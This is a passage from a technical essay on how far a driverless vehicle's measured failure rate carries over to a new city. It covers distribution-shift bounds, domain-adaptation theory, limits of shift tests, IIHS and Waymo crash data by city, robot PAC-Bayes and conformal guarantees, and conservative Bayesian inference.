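| 3,000 | 10⁻³ | 10⁻⁶ |
| 30,000 | 10⁻⁴ | 10⁻⁷ |
| 300,000 | 10⁻⁵ | 10⁻⁸ |

The first 3,000 miles in snow lower the limit for city B by a factor of about 1,000, which no amount of driving in city A could do. Miles deliberately driven in new conditions are therefore far more useful than additional miles in familiar ones. Kalra and Paddock's imagined fleet of 100 cars would cover 300,000 miles in five days if it could find continuous snow, but would need nearly 14 years to collect as many snowy miles by driving around city B.

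The test miles also have to include the kinds of snow that city B gets. Suppose a tenth of city B's snow is heavy, and the service drives all 300,000 miles in light snow. Heavy snow still makes up one mile in 10,000, and the service has no evidence from it, so the limit for city B goes back up to about 10⁻⁴. Bringing the limit back down would take 30,000 clean miles in heavy snow.

This target also allows a high risk for people who travel in snow. A rate of 10⁻⁵ is one fatal crash per 100,000 miles, hundreds of times the average human driver's rate, and it meets the target only because snow is rare. A regulator who wanted the rate in snow to be at most 10⁻⁸ would have to require 300 million miles of driving in snow without a fatal crash.

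In a real launch, other unfamiliar situations would each need evidence too, and the developer might not know what they are. Survey cars could help. If they drove a million miles in the new city and met nothing unfamiliar, the developer could conclude with 95% confidence that at most three miles in a million contain something unfamiliar. The failure rate could still be 300 times the rate the developer is trying to demonstrate.

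### Capping how much more common a situation becomes

Another bound works better when the new environment has the same situations in different proportions. Suppose no situation is more than w times as frequent in the new environment as in the old one, so that B(x) ≤ w × A(x) for every x. Multiplying both sides by f(x) and adding up gives:

rate in B ≤ w × rate in A

For example, take two cities that differ only in rain, with ten wet days a year in one and a hundred in the other. Rain is ten times as frequent in the wetter city, so w is 10, and multiplying a limit of 10⁻⁸ by w gives 10⁻⁷, which is still very small. The total variation distance is 90/365, or about 0.25, and adding it to the limit gives a useless bound that would allow a fatal crash every four miles.

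The cap assumes the worst case, in which all the failures happen in the situations whose frequency grows most. It also requires every situation in the new environment to have occurred in the old one. If city A had recorded 300 snowy miles in its 300 million, w would be 1,000 and the limit for city B would be 10⁻⁵. If city A had no snow, there would be no finite w.

A related technique, importance weighting, uses the ratio for every situation instead of only the largest one. It weights each old result by how much more common its situation is in the new environment. *Conformal Risk Control under Non-Monotone Losses* (2026) uses this to control error rates when the environment changes, but assumes that the ratios are known. In *Certify or Refuse* (2026), certificates based on estimated weights needed far more samples than those based on the true weights, and the method certified nothing on its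 one real workload, even with a tolerated error rate of 20%. Weighting also does little for a failure-free record, because a weighted average of zeros is still zero, and the developer still needs an upper limit on the error rate that allows for chance.

### Bishop and Povyakalo's bound

*Deriving a frequentist conservative confidence bound for probability of failure per demand* (Bishop and Povyakalo, 2016) gives such a limit for nuclear protection systems, which shut down a reactor in an emergency. Engineers test these systems on several classes of simulated emergency. The software at the British plant Sizewell B, for instance, was tested on 5,000 simulated emergencies to support a claim of at most one failure per 1,000 emergencies. The usual calculation requires the mix of tests to match the mix of real emergencies, which nobody knows exactly.

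Suppose class i makes up a share pᵢ of real use, and the system has passed all nᵢ of its tests in that class. If its failure probability there is qᵢ, the chance of a clean record over all classes is about e^(−sum of nᵢqᵢ). For 95% confidence, we consider every combination of failure probabilities that would give a clean record at least a 5% chance. That means:

sum of nᵢqᵢ ≤ ln 20 ≈ 3

The worst case is the combination that makes the overall failure rate, the sum of pᵢqᵢ, as large as possible within this budget of 3. Spending the whole budget on class i produces an overall rate of 3pᵢ/nᵢ, so the worst case puts all of it on the class with the largest ratio of use to tests:

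failure rate in use ≤ 3 × the largest value of pᵢ/nᵢ

A class with fewer than three tests needs separate treatment, because its failure probability can't exceed 1. If the tests match real use, the limit is 3/n. Otherwise, it is multiplied by the largest ratio of a class's frequency in the new environment to its frequency in the tests, which is the cap w.

In a numerical example, 3,000 error-free tests across five classes give an upper limit of about 0.001 on the error rate. One class had only six tests, or 0.2% of the total. If that class makes up 10.2% of real use, the limit rises to 0.04. Adding 300 error-free tests of that class lowers it to 0.0022. Without the extra tests, an earlier formula by Ehrenberger gives 0.0021 for the same real use, which is about 19 times too low.

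For city B, adding the separate limits for dry roads and snow gives a total of 2 × 10⁻⁸, guaranteed at only 90% confidence because either limit could be wrong. This is slightly too cautious, because if both rates were at their limits, a clean record in both conditions would be very unlikely. Bishop and Povyakalo's formula accounts for this and gives 10⁻⁸ at 95% confidence, from 300 million miles on dry roads and 300,000 in snow.

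They advise adding tests in rare classes before the profile changes. Ensuring at least five tests in each of 50 very rare classes would take at most 250 extra tests, compared with the 4,600 needed to show a failure rate of 0.001 at 99% confidence. This small addition protects against a change in profile if engineers know the classes and the failure probability within each class stays the same.

The second condition is doubtful for neural networks. Ryan and McDermid, in *Will the real Operating Domain please stand up?*, note that people describe an operating domain in terms of roads, weather and traffic, whereas a network processes arrays of numbers. Conditions that are hard for people, such as fog, may be easy for the network, and conditions that are easy for people may be hard for it. In one of their examples, a detector labels street art on a building as a bus. That detector could make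 more errors in a city with more murals, even if every class on the engineers' list occurred as often as before. Ryan and McDermid propose examining the network to find the domain it actually handles, though they aren't sure how feasible this is. Sensors also age, as Abrecht and colleagues note, so the numbers can change even if the streets stay the same.

### When the right response changes

All the bounds so far assume that f(x), the chance of failing in a given situation, is the same in both environments. They cover changes in how often situations occur, but not changes in what counts as correct driving.

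Suppose city C has the same operational profile as city A but bans right turns on red, which city A allows. If the car makes such turns on 1% of its miles in city A, it could break the law on 1% of its miles in city C. The total variation distance is zero and w is 1, so both bounds wrongly carry the old rate over unchanged. A valid bound needs another term for the average change in f(x). *A theory of learning from different domains* (Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues, 2010) includes one in its version of the total variation bound.

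Engineers can look up a traffic law and program it in, but local habits are harder to find out. If drivers in city C expect oncoming cars to let them turn left as soon as the light changes, a car that sets off normally may be hit more often there, even though the definition of a crash is the same in both cities. Including the law and local habits in the description of a situation turns the difference between cities into a difference in how often each situation occurs. For example, "a red light where turning is banned" never occurs in city A. Changing the description doesn't provide any evidence about how the car handles that situation.

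Machine learning researchers usually use "covariate shift" for a change only in how often different inputs occur. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) uses "concept shift" for a change in the definition of a label. Only a covariate shift necessarily changes the distribution of unlabelled data, which lacks the correct answers.

*Available Guardrails* (2026) reports an experiment on requests to a virtual assistant in which changes in the correct outcomes were harder to handle than changes in the mix of requests. The system answered only when its confidence was high enough. When the share of out-of-scope requests rose to 30%, 75.3% of its answers were correct. Exact reweighting raised that to 93.5%, though the system then answered only 45.5% of requests. Reweighting could not help when the correct outcomes changed and the inputs didn't. Recalibrating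 with fresh labels helped with a 5% change but roughly halved the share of requests answered. With a 10% change, the recalibrated system stopped answering altogether. Monitoring with 2,000 probes detected a 2.5% change only 11.3% of the time.

### The domain-adaptation bound

The total variation distance counts every difference between two cities, including ones that have no effect on the vehicle, such as the color of the street signs' posts. Ben-David and colleagues proved a bound that counts only differences relevant to a given family of models. It applies to a yes-or-no classifier, such as a network that decides whether an image contains a pedestrian:

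error in B ≤ error in A + ½ divergence + λ

The last two terms are defined over all networks of the same design. Any two of these networks disagree at some rate in city A and at some rate in city B, and half the divergence is the largest gap between those two rates across all pairs. The joint error, λ, is the lowest value that any single network can achieve for the sum of its error rates in the two cities.

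The proof takes three steps. Let h be the network in the car and h* the one with the lowest joint error.

1. In city B, h can be wrong only where h* is wrong or where the two disagree. So its error there is at most h*'s error in B plus their rate of disagreement in B.
2. By the definition of divergence, that rate of disagreement is at most their rate of disagreement in A plus half the divergence.
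3. In city A, the two can disagree only where one of them is wrong. So their rate of disagreement there is at most the sum of their errors in A.

Adding these up gives the bound, since h*'s errors in A and B together are λ.

Developers can estimate the divergence from unlabelled images by training a classifier to tell the two cities apart. The more accurate the classifier, the larger the divergence. In principle, this requires the best possible classifier of the relevant kind, which is generally impractical to find. The estimate also needs a margin that depends on the VC dimension. For a VC dimension of 100,000 and a billion images from each city, the formula of Ben-David and colleagues gives a margin of about 26 percentage points. Large networks can also respond to almost any visible difference, so considering only one family of models may not reduce the divergence much.

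The service can't estimate the joint error λ without labels from city B. *A survey on domain adaptation theory* (2020) notes that estimating this term usually requires at least some labelled data from the new environment. To show that λ is at most 10⁻⁵, the service would need at least 300,000 labelled images from city B, and it could use those images to test the car's own network directly.

| What the bounds require | Can unlabelled data from city B supply it? |
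|---|---|
| Total variation distance | Only for a manageable list of situations, not for arbitrary profiles |
| Cap w | Only for situations common enough to count in both cities |
| Divergence | Yes, but with a large margin for large networks |
| Joint error λ | No |
| Change in what counts as correct | No |

For a whole vehicle, the equivalent of a label is whether the vehicle would have failed. Human-driven survey cars can record how often it snows in city B and what the streets look like in snow, but their logs don't show whether the automated vehicle would have crashed.

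### Impossibility results

The bound describes a network trained in city A and moved to city B unchanged. *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation* (Ben-David, Luu and colleagues, 2010) proves that even methods that also learn from unlabelled images of city B cannot, in general, do without the bound's divergence and joint error terms. The result concerns three assumptions: that the divergence is small, that the joint error is small, and that each input has the same correct answer in both environments. The first two together are enough for learning to succeed. If either is missing, adding the third doesn't make up for it. For any learner and any number of examples, there is then a case in which, with a probability of at least one half, the learner's error in the new environment is at least 50%.

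The proof for a large joint error uses a simple family of models, such as rules that brake whenever an obstacle is closer than some distance t. Every obstacle stands an odd number of centimeters away in the old environment, where braking is never correct, and an even number away in the new one. The divergence is tiny because the obstacles are spread over the same range in both environments. No distance occurs in both, so no input has two different correct answers. But the unlabelled data from the new environment would be the same whether braking there was always correct or never correct, so any learner's error rates in these two cases add up to 100%.

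Real obstacles don't behave like this, and the theorems, like the no-free-lunch theorems, are about the worst case. People and animals adapt to new environments all the time. But the example shows a weakness in the common assumption that the same situation has the same correct response. No two camera images are identical, so we can infer very little about city B from this assumption unless similar images also have similar correct responses.

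The paper that proves the theorems also tests the idea of giving more weight to old examples that resemble the new environment. It constructs two tasks that a learner can't tell apart using the available data. Reweighting cuts the error from 100% to zero in one and raises it from zero to 100% in the other.

Later results are similar. Ben-David and Urner's *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* shows that even under very strong assumptions about how the environments are related, the number of examples needed grows without limit as the number of possible inputs grows, but that in some settings most of those examples can be unlabelled. Another approach trains a network to represent images from both environments in the same way, so that snow and dry asphalt produce similar inputs to its later layers. *On Learning Invariant Representations for Domain Adaptation* gives a simple example in which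 the representations match perfectly and the error in the old environment is small, but the network still fails in the new one.

### Recent attempts to certify under shift

Newer work has tightened the bounds, but labels are still needed. Stavropoulos (2026), in *Multiaccuracy as an Error Benchmark for Learning with Distribution Shift*, found a training objective that removes the old environment's error from the domain-adaptation bound, leaving the divergence and λ. Since λ is at least as large as the lowest error any model in the family can reach in the old environment, removing that error term can at most halve the bound if the divergence stays the same. Stavropoulos notes that λ is unavoidable in the worst case.

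*Equivalence of Coarse and Fine-Grained Models for Learning with Distribution Shift* (Klivans, Patel and colleagues, 2026) studies two kinds of learner that can refuse to make predictions. One accepts or rejects the whole new environment, much like a decision about whether to launch in city B. The other rejects individual inputs, like a car that pulls over when it doesn't recognise a scene. The paper proves that an efficient method for the first can be converted into one for the second, and that both are probably intractable, even for very simple models, without assumptions about the training data. The guarantees assume that one rule from a known family gives the correct answers in both environments, so they don't cover a change in traffic law. A learner can also meet the guarantees by rejecting every snowy image, which is safe only if the car has somewhere to stop.

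*Certified Learning under Distribution Shift* (Gokavarapu, Gadde and colleagues, 2026) offers a bound that looks easier to use but is wrong as stated. It adds to the old error how far the inputs have moved, multiplied by the model's sensitivity to changes in its input, calculated from the network's parameters. A detector that always reports an empty road has a sensitivity of zero, so if it made no errors on empty roads, the bound would give it zero error on crowded ones too. The mistake is that the proof treats two different scenes as having the same correct answer. A valid version would require the probability of failure to change slowly between scenes. To keep snow's contribution at or below 10⁻⁸, the service would have to show that this probability rises by no more than 10⁻⁵ between a dry scene and a snowy one, which is essentially what it had to show in the first place.

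Work on vehicle reliability often treats old evidence as either fully applicable or unusable. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (2026), for example, restricts its results to periods between significant changes in software or environment. In *Reusing Operational Evidence After Context Changes*, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Khastgir and Zhao (2026) seek an intermediate approach using conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), which starts from partial prior beliefs and reports the least favorable conclusion consistent with them and the data. In their example, a vehicle moves from winter to summer driving in the same city. Adverse scenarios fall from 14% to 9% of all scenarios, and on that basis an assessor is 90% confident that summer is no more dangerous than winter.

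After 200 clean summer scenarios and no winter evidence, the assessor can be at least 84.4% confident that the summer failure rate is below one in 1,000. A further 1,000 clean winter scenarios raise this to only 89.9%, and more winter scenarios add little after that. The 1,000 winter scenarios replace about 120 summer ones. This gain depends on moving from harder conditions to easier ones, here from winter to summer. The service in city A is moving to harder conditions, and there is no comparable reason to think that its failure rate will be no higher in snow.

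### Why a check for shift can't replace the miles

If a developer instead compares logs from the two cities with a statistical test and finds no difference, this shows only that any shift is too small for the test to detect reliably. The old failure rate may still not carry over. If the test can miss a total variation distance of 1%, the new failure rate could be as high as 1% per mile.

No practical test is sensitive enough to rule out a dangerous difference between the two cities. Suppose city B contains one kind of situation that never occurs in city A, comes up once per 100 million miles, and always causes a fatal crash. It adds 10⁻⁸ per mile to the failure rate, as much as city A's entire limit. Survey cars would have to drive 300 million miles in city B to have a 95% chance of encountering it once. If the automated vehicle drove those miles itself without a fatal crash, that record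 would establish the limit for city B directly.

Testing for any difference at all takes far more data. According to *Faster Algorithms for Testing under Conditional Sampling* (2015), comparing an unknown profile with a known one over k kinds of situation takes on the order of √k/ε² observations, where ε is twice the total variation distance. For 1,000 kinds and a distance of 10⁻⁸, that is roughly 8 × 10¹⁶ observations. Most of them are needed to rule out tiny changes in how often common situations occur, and such changes hardly affect safety. For example, if rain rises from 5% of miles to 5.000001%, the cap w is barely above 1.

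Tests on real images miss much larger changes. *Beyond Marginal Monitoring* (2026) reran a standard shift-detection benchmark on samples of 1,000 images. When both the images and the mix of labels changed, three tests detected the shift every time on handwritten digits but only about 60% of the time on CIFAR-10 photographs. When the photographs contained small alterations designed to fool a network, two tests never detected them and the third detected them 7% of the time. These alterations can cause many errors while barely changing the distribution of pixel values.

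*Latent Two-Sample Testing for Fair Autonomous Vehicle Road Evaluation* (2026) trains a classifier to tell two sets of data apart and converts its accuracy into a measure of the shift between them. In one experiment with 20,000 synthetic points, chance would move that measure by around one percentage point. The classifier's accuracy also gives only a lower limit on the total variation distance, because a better classifier might find differences this one missed.

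Changes that affect only a small group of cases are especially hard to find. *Who experiences large model decay and why?* (2025) notes that its own method and existing tests lose power as the affected group gets rarer, and it has users set the smallest group and the smallest change they care about. For the service in city A, the smallest group and change that matter would be far below what the test could detect.

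Checking for a specific, known difference is much easier. If snowy miles were spread evenly over the year, survey cars in city B would have a 95% chance of encountering snow within 3,000 miles. But snow comes in winter, so cars that surveyed the city only in summer would find no difference from city A however far they drove.

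## Counting cities instead of miles

A failure rate measured in city A can't be applied to city B without evidence from city B. A developer that already operates in several cities can instead assume that those cities and the next one are random draws from the same larger population. Its driving record then supports a claim about a city where the vehicle has never driven, but the sample size for that claim is the number of cities, not the number of miles.

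Suppose a vehicle has served ten cities and had an acceptable crash rate in all of them. The clean-mile calculation then applies with cities in place of miles. At 95% confidence, the upper limit on s, the share of the population that would give an unacceptable result, is:

s = 1 − 0.05^(1/10) ≈ 26%

So a quarter of all cities could still be unacceptable, however many miles the vehicle has driven in the first ten. The limit on that share is 45% with five cities and 19% with 14, the number Waymo now serves. Lowering it to 5% takes 59 cities, and to 1% takes 299.

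Developers also still need to count miles to show that each city's result is acceptable. To show a human-level death rate separately in ten cities, a fleet would need to drive 275 million miles without a death in each city, or 2.75 billion miles in all.

The premise also limits the chance of seeing ten acceptable cities and then an unacceptable one. If eleven cities come in random order, the last is the worst of them with probability 1/11, so the chance is at most about 9%.

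### How clustering shrinks the sample

A developer might try to enlarge the sample by counting neighborhoods. But neighborhoods in one city share its weather, laws and driving habits, so each additional one provides less new information than a neighborhood somewhere else. Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

effective sample size = number of observations / design effect

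Here m is the number of observations in each cluster, and ρ measures how alike observations from the same cluster are. It is 0 if two neighborhoods in one city are no more alike than two from different cities, and 1 if all the neighborhoods in a city give the same result. With 50 neighborhoods in each of ten cities and a ρ of 0.2, the design effect is 10.8, so the 500 neighborhoods provide about as much information as 46 independent ones. Adding more neighborhoods in the same ten cities could never raise that effective number above 50.

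The same formula works for miles. If crashes are rare and c is the standard deviation of the cities' crash rates divided by their average, it becomes:

design effect ≈ 1 + c² × expected crashes per city

If vehicles drive 30 million miles in each of ten cities, with an average of 0.7 injury crashes per million miles and a c of 0.5, the cities average about 21 crashes each and the design effect is 6.25. For estimating the average rate over all cities in the population, the 300 million miles are equivalent to only 48 million, and more driving in the same ten cities can never raise that above 57 million.

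For fatal crashes at a rate of one per 100 million miles, the same c gives a design effect of only 1.08, because chance matters far more than differences between cities when there are so few crashes. But c could be much larger. If one city in a hundred had all the fatal crashes, c² would be 99 and the design effect about 31. A random sample of ten cities would miss such a city 90% of the time, so the record would be little help in choosing c.

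### The IIHS study, city by city

*Rise of the machines* (Teoh, Kidd and Riexinger, 2026) is the full version of the July 2026 IIHS study. The researchers started with 1,692 crash reports that companies had filed with the federal government between July 2021 and December 2024. They removed duplicates, incidents off public roads and other unsuitable cases, which left 736 crashes. They then read the description of each crash and judged whether a reasonable person would have reported it to the police. They answered yes or maybe for 159 crashes, including 64 that involved Waymo cars with nobody at the wheel. They could calculate a crash rate only for Waymo, because no other company publishes its mileage.

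Those 64 crashes in about 50 million miles make 1.28 per million miles. Human drivers had 4.06 police-reported crashes per million miles in the same urban areas, excluding freeways. Waymo's rate was therefore 68% lower, with a 95% range of 60% to 75%. That range describes the average over four places, which differed considerably:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo crashes | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
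|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 28.2 million | 31 | 1.10 | 4.63 | −76% |
| San Francisco | 16.0 million | 25 | 1.56 | 2.40 | −35% |
| Los Angeles | 5.2 million | 6 | 1.16 | 4.01 | −71% |
| Austin | 0.56 million | 2 | 3.60 | 3.48 | +4% |

The Austin result means very little because, with two crashes, the true rate could be anything from 87% below the human rate to almost four times that rate. But chance is unlikely to explain the gap between Phoenix and San Francisco. After allowing for chance in Waymo's crash counts, the reduction was between 66% and 84% in Phoenix and between 4% and 58% in San Francisco.

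Some of that gap probably comes from the human data. Injury crashes make up 53% of police-reported crashes in the San Francisco area but only 29% in Phoenix, which suggests the police around San Francisco record fewer minor crashes. Arizona also has a lower damage threshold for reports, $300 compared with $1,000 in California. Both differences would make Waymo look better in Phoenix. For injury crashes alone, the reductions in the three larger cities are all between about 75% and 82%, although they are based on only 14 Waymo crashes.

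Waymo publishes its own comparison of injury crashes for five cities, through June 2026:

| City | Waymo miles | Waymo rate per million miles | Human rate | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 million | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% |
| San Francisco | 82.4 million | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 million | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% |
| Austin | 21.1 million | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% |
| Atlanta | 8.6 million | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% |

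San Francisco now has the largest reduction, whereas IIHS found that it had the smallest among the three larger cities. The human benchmark explains most of this reversal. Without its correction for unreported crashes, Waymo's benchmark is 1.33 injury crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 1.69 in Los Angeles, close to the 1.33 and 1.73 that Teoh and colleagues found. In San Francisco it is 4.56, compared with their 1.27. Their figure covers a much wider area that includes Oakland, whereas Waymo gives more weight to the streets where its cars drive most. Waymo's approach is fairer in principle, but a benchmark more than three times as high deserves an independent check.

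More driving has hardly changed the differences between cities. In Waymo's data through December 2025, which covered 100 million fewer miles, the reductions were 71% in Phoenix, 90% in San Francisco, 64% in Los Angeles and 80% in Austin.

### An illustration: predicting the next city

The calculation below is only an illustration of what these results would imply for a new city if the cities really were a random sample. It uses the three larger cities in the IIHS study and treats each measured rate as exact.

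Waymo's crash rate was 0.24 times the human rate in Phoenix, 0.65 times in San Francisco and 0.29 times in Los Angeles. Because these are ratios, it makes sense to work with their logarithms, so that halving and doubling count as equally large changes. The average of the logarithms corresponds to a ratio of 0.36, and their standard deviation is 0.53. If the logarithms follow a bell curve, the 95% prediction interval for one more city is:

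average ± t × standard deviation × √(1 + 1/k)

Here k is the number of cities, and t widens the interval to account for estimating the spread from so few of them. For three cities, t is 4.30, and the interval for the next city's ratio runs from about 0.03 to 4.9. Automated vehicles in the next city could therefore have anywhere from about 97% fewer crashes than human drivers to nearly five times as many.

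Most of that width comes from having only three cities. If ten cities had the same average and spread, the interval would be 0.10 to 1.25. With an unlimited number of cities, it would still be 0.13 to 1.0, because the ratio differs from city to city. More miles in the same three cities would help less, since chance within each city accounts for only a little over a quarter of the variance between them. To narrow the interval further, researchers would have to explain why the ratio varies, for example by using better-matched human benchmarks or predicting from cities with similar streets and weather.

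The same calculation with Waymo's five injury ratios gives an interval of 0.04 to 0.93. The spread between cities is almost unchanged, so the drop in the upper end comes from having two more cities and a lower average.

Waymo's crash rate varies much less across the five cities than its ratio to the human rate does. It ranges from 0.52 to 0.86 injury crashes per million miles, while the human benchmark ranges from 1.95 to 6.71. A prediction interval for Waymo's rate in a sixth city runs from 0.34 to 1.31. Even the upper end is below the lowest of the five human benchmarks, though only barely without the correction for unreported crashes. This is fairly good evidence that Waymo's rate would also be below the human rate in another city of the same kind.

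### How companies choose cities

The next city may not resemble the earlier ones. Companies choose cities for their demand, their laws and how well they expect the cars to perform there. None of Waymo's five cities gets much snow, for example. Teoh and colleagues warn that their results may not apply to places where Waymo launches later.

Waymo's *2025 year in review* (2025) describes early groundwork for service in more than 20 additional cities, including Tokyo and London. Traffic in both cities drives on the left, a condition Waymo could not have tested on the streets of any American city. If a company starts with easier cities, its early results will make later cities look safer than they are.

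Other departures from random sampling work in the company's favor. A company learns from each launch, so its tenth may go better than its first. It also tests in a new city before launching there, and can delay the launch or leave out difficult roads. The population of interest is then the cities that pass this screening. These should be safer than cities picked at random, but only if the screening detects the problems that matter.

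Choosing the launch order at random from a published list of cities would justify the premise much better, but companies have commercial reasons not to do this. Even with a random order, the cities would share software, so one bad update could make the results unacceptable in all of them at once.

### Robots in randomly chosen environments

Robotics researchers can meet the sampling assumption more easily because a computer can generate thousands of small environments at random. *PAC-Bayes Control* (Majumdar, Farid and Sonar, 2018) applies PAC-Bayes bounds by treating a whole environment, rather than a single image, as one sample. In one experiment, a simulated wheeled robot drove for five seconds among 20 to 40 randomly placed cylinders, and any collision counted as a failure. The method chose a probability distribution over 50 steering rules to minimize the guaranteed upper bound on the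 collision rate in new environments from the same generator.

| Training environments | Guaranteed limit on the collision rate | Rate in 100,000 new environments |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 17.8% | 8.7% |
| 500 | 13.5% | 8.4% |
| 1,000 | 12.1% | 8.8% |
| 10,000 | 9.6% | 8.3% |

The limits hold with 99% confidence and, like the clean-mile limit, apply only to the average. They are much tighter than the PAC-Bayes limits for image networks, partly because there were only 50 rules to choose from, which kept the KL term to at most ln 50, or about 3.9. The KL term for the digit-recognition network was at least 6,400.

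Using 1,000 simulated environments, the method also guaranteed that a small drone would get through at least 88.6% of new ones without a collision. The drone succeeded in 18 of 20 real trials, which is consistent with the guarantee but also with a true success rate as low as 72%.

Majumdar and colleagues extended the method to environments from a different distribution, provided that its KL divergence from the old one stays below a known value. When they allowed for larger obstacles, with a divergence of 0.0819, the guaranteed upper limit on the collision rate after 10,000 environments was 18.5%, and the actual rate was 8.0%. The same allowance would be far too large for the failure rates that driving requires, because it would turn a known rate of 10⁻⁸ into an upper limit of about 0.7%. For a move from city A to snowy city B, the divergence, like the cap w, is infinite.

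A later method supplements the real environments with ones from a generative model. *Stronger Generalization Guarantees for Robot Learning* (2021) reports an upper limit of 0.168 on the expected cost, on a scale from 0 to 1, after 4,480 environments.

### Calibrating a robot's perception

Dixit, Mei and colleagues (2024), in *Perceive With Confidence*, guarantee the perception system instead of the steering rule. Their four-legged robot uses a pretrained network that draws a box around each obstacle. The boxes are sometimes too small or in the wrong place, so the method enlarges all of them by a fixed margin, which it finds in three steps:

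1. Generate 400 simulated rooms, each with one to five randomly placed chairs.
2. In each room, find the smallest margin that makes the boxes cover every visible chair from all 2,000 positions the robot's planner might use.
3. Sort the 400 margins and choose one large enough for at least 85% of new rooms, with an allowance for chance in the sample.

This is a form of conformal prediction, which uses the ranking of past errors to bound the next one. Enlarging the boxes changes the robot's route, and therefore what its camera records, so an average over the old route would no longer apply. For this reason, the method checks every position.

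The resulting margin was about 0.75 meters. With 99% confidence over the choice of the 400 rooms, the boxes cover all the visible chairs in at least 85% of new rooms from the same distribution. A planner that never enters space it can't confirm as free therefore has a collision rate of at most 15%.

The robot had no collisions in 100 new simulated rooms. It was safe in 90% of 30 real rooms, while a version calibrated on average errors hit a chair in half of them. The real rooms contained four to eight chairs and included deliberately awkward layouts, so they did not come from the distribution that the guarantee covers. The real-room results are encouraging evidence that the margin works beyond that distribution, but they don't test the theorem.

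The chairs also stood still, whereas people move differently when a robot changes its plan. *Interaction-aware Conformal Prediction for Crowd Navigation* (2025) points out that this breaks guarantees based on how people moved before. Its method recalculates the safety margins using simulated people who respond to each new plan, so its guarantee depends on how closely the simulated people resemble real ones. Automated vehicles have the same difficulty because other drivers react to them.

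Recent methods handle more varied surroundings, but they still depend on what the calibration data contain. *Safe Planning in Unknown Environments Using Conformalized Semantic Maps* (2025) handles maps that label different kinds of object, and assumes that new environments come from the same distribution as the calibration environments. According to *CoSMO* (2026), calibration done in advance fails when the robot meets a kind of object it has never seen. CoSMO instead adds new kinds of object during operation, using delayed feedback from an expert.

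### Why these guarantees stop far above crash rates

Part of the reason is that the robots in these experiments often fail. A robot that hits something in one of every twelve five-second runs falls far short of the safety standard for a taxi.

Even a perfect robot would need far more environments to guarantee a very low failure rate. A new environment has a 1/(N + 1) chance of being worse than all N calibration environments, so conformal prediction can't guarantee a failure rate below that. For any lower target, the required margin becomes infinite and the robot has to treat the whole room as occupied. With 400 rooms, the lowest failure rate conformal prediction can guarantee is about 0.25% on average over calibration samples, or 1.1% with 99% confidence in the particular sample. The PAC-Bayes bound has a similar floor. With 10,000 environments, no collisions and a posterior equal to the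 prior, it still gives an upper limit of about 0.1%.

Guaranteeing a failure rate of 10⁻⁸ per environment would take about 100 million environments. If each environment is one mile of road, this is the same as the clean-mile calculation, and the guarantee again covers only roads like those in the sample. If each environment is a city, the world has far too few cities.

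## Adding prior knowledge and allowing for software changes

By the time a driverless taxi goes on a public road, engineers have reviewed its design, tested its parts and run its software in simulation. The clean-mile calculation leaves out all of that work, but Bayesian statistics can include it. The vehicle's assessor states how plausible each possible failure rate was before the road test, which is called the prior. Bayes' theorem combines the prior with the test record to give updated probabilities, called the posterior.

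### Why a full prior is hard to justify

A full prior gives a probability to every range of failure rates. Nobody has evidence that detailed, so statisticians often assume a standard curve. The choice of curve hardly matters if the record contains many failures, but it can matter a great deal if the record contains none.

Suppose an assessor wants a 95% probability that a vehicle's death rate is no higher than Kalra and Paddock's human figure of 1.09 per 100 million miles. A prior that treats every rate as equally plausible requires 275 million miles without a death. The Jeffreys prior, another standard choice for people who claim no special knowledge, gives more weight to rates near zero and requires only about 176 million. The difference of 99 million miles comes entirely from the choice of prior, and the assessor has no evidence for either one.

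In conservative Bayesian inference (CBI), the assessor states only what they can defend, such as "I am 90% confident that the rate is at most one per billion miles". Infinitely many priors are consistent with that statement, so CBI finds the one that gives the lowest posterior confidence in the claim and reports that confidence. The assessor doesn't have to believe this prior. According to *Conservative Software Reliability Assessments Using Collections of Bayesian Inference Problems* (2025), it represents beliefs that are consistent with the assessor's and lead to a conservative interpretation of the evidence.

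### Finding the worst prior

Let p be the failure rate that the assessor wants to claim as an upper limit, ε a lower rate that the engineers were aiming for, and θ the assessor's prior confidence that they achieved it. A vehicle with failure rate x has a chance of about e^(−nx) of driving n miles without a failure. To find the worst prior, we put each share of the probability where it helps the claim least:

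- The share θ has to lie between 0 and ε. Clean miles favor low rates, so the least helpful place is the top of that range, at ε.
- The remaining 1 − θ lies above ε. Any of it between ε and p would still support the claim, so the worst prior has none there.
- Above p, clean miles count most strongly against the highest rates. The least helpful place is therefore just above p, where the vehicle is only barely too dangerous.

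The worst prior therefore has only two points. After n clean miles, the odds in favor of the claim are:

θ/(1 − θ) × e^(n(p − ε))

A confidence of 95% means odds of 19 to 1, which gives:

n = (ln 19 − ln(θ/(1 − θ))) / (p − ε)

Suppose the claim for the service in city A is a rate of at most 10⁻⁸ per mile, and the engineers aimed for 10⁻⁹. An assessor who is 90% confident that they succeeded starts with odds of 9 to 1, and the driving only has to raise those odds to 19 to 1. An assessor who is 50% confident starts with even odds and needs about four times as many miles to reach 19 to 1.

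| Prior confidence that the rate is at most 10⁻⁹ | Clean miles for 95% confidence in 10⁻⁸ |
|---|---|
| 10% | 571 million |
| 50% | 327 million |
| 70% | 233 million |
| 90% | 83 million |
| 95% | 0 |

Without prior knowledge, the requirement is 300 million miles, so CBI requires fewer only if the assessor starts out more than about 56% confident. But the comparison is loose, because the 95% in CBI is the assessor's probability for this vehicle, not a confidence level.

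With only this partial belief, the assessor cannot claim a limit below ε, however many clean miles the vehicle drives, because the belief doesn't specify how probable those lower rates are. Limits just above ε require more clean miles than the 3/p rule does. With 90% prior confidence, a claim of 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ takes about 7.5 billion clean miles instead of 2.7 billion.

### Where the confidence comes from

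*Assessing the Safety and Reliability of Autonomous Vehicles from Road Testing* (Zhao, Robu and colleagues, 2019) applies CBI to automated vehicles, using the example of a company that aims to make its vehicles 100 times safer than human drivers. If the company were 90% confident before testing that it had met this goal, it would need 69 million miles without a death to show a human-level death rate, compared with Kalra and Paddock's 275 million. If it were 10% confident, it would need 476 million.

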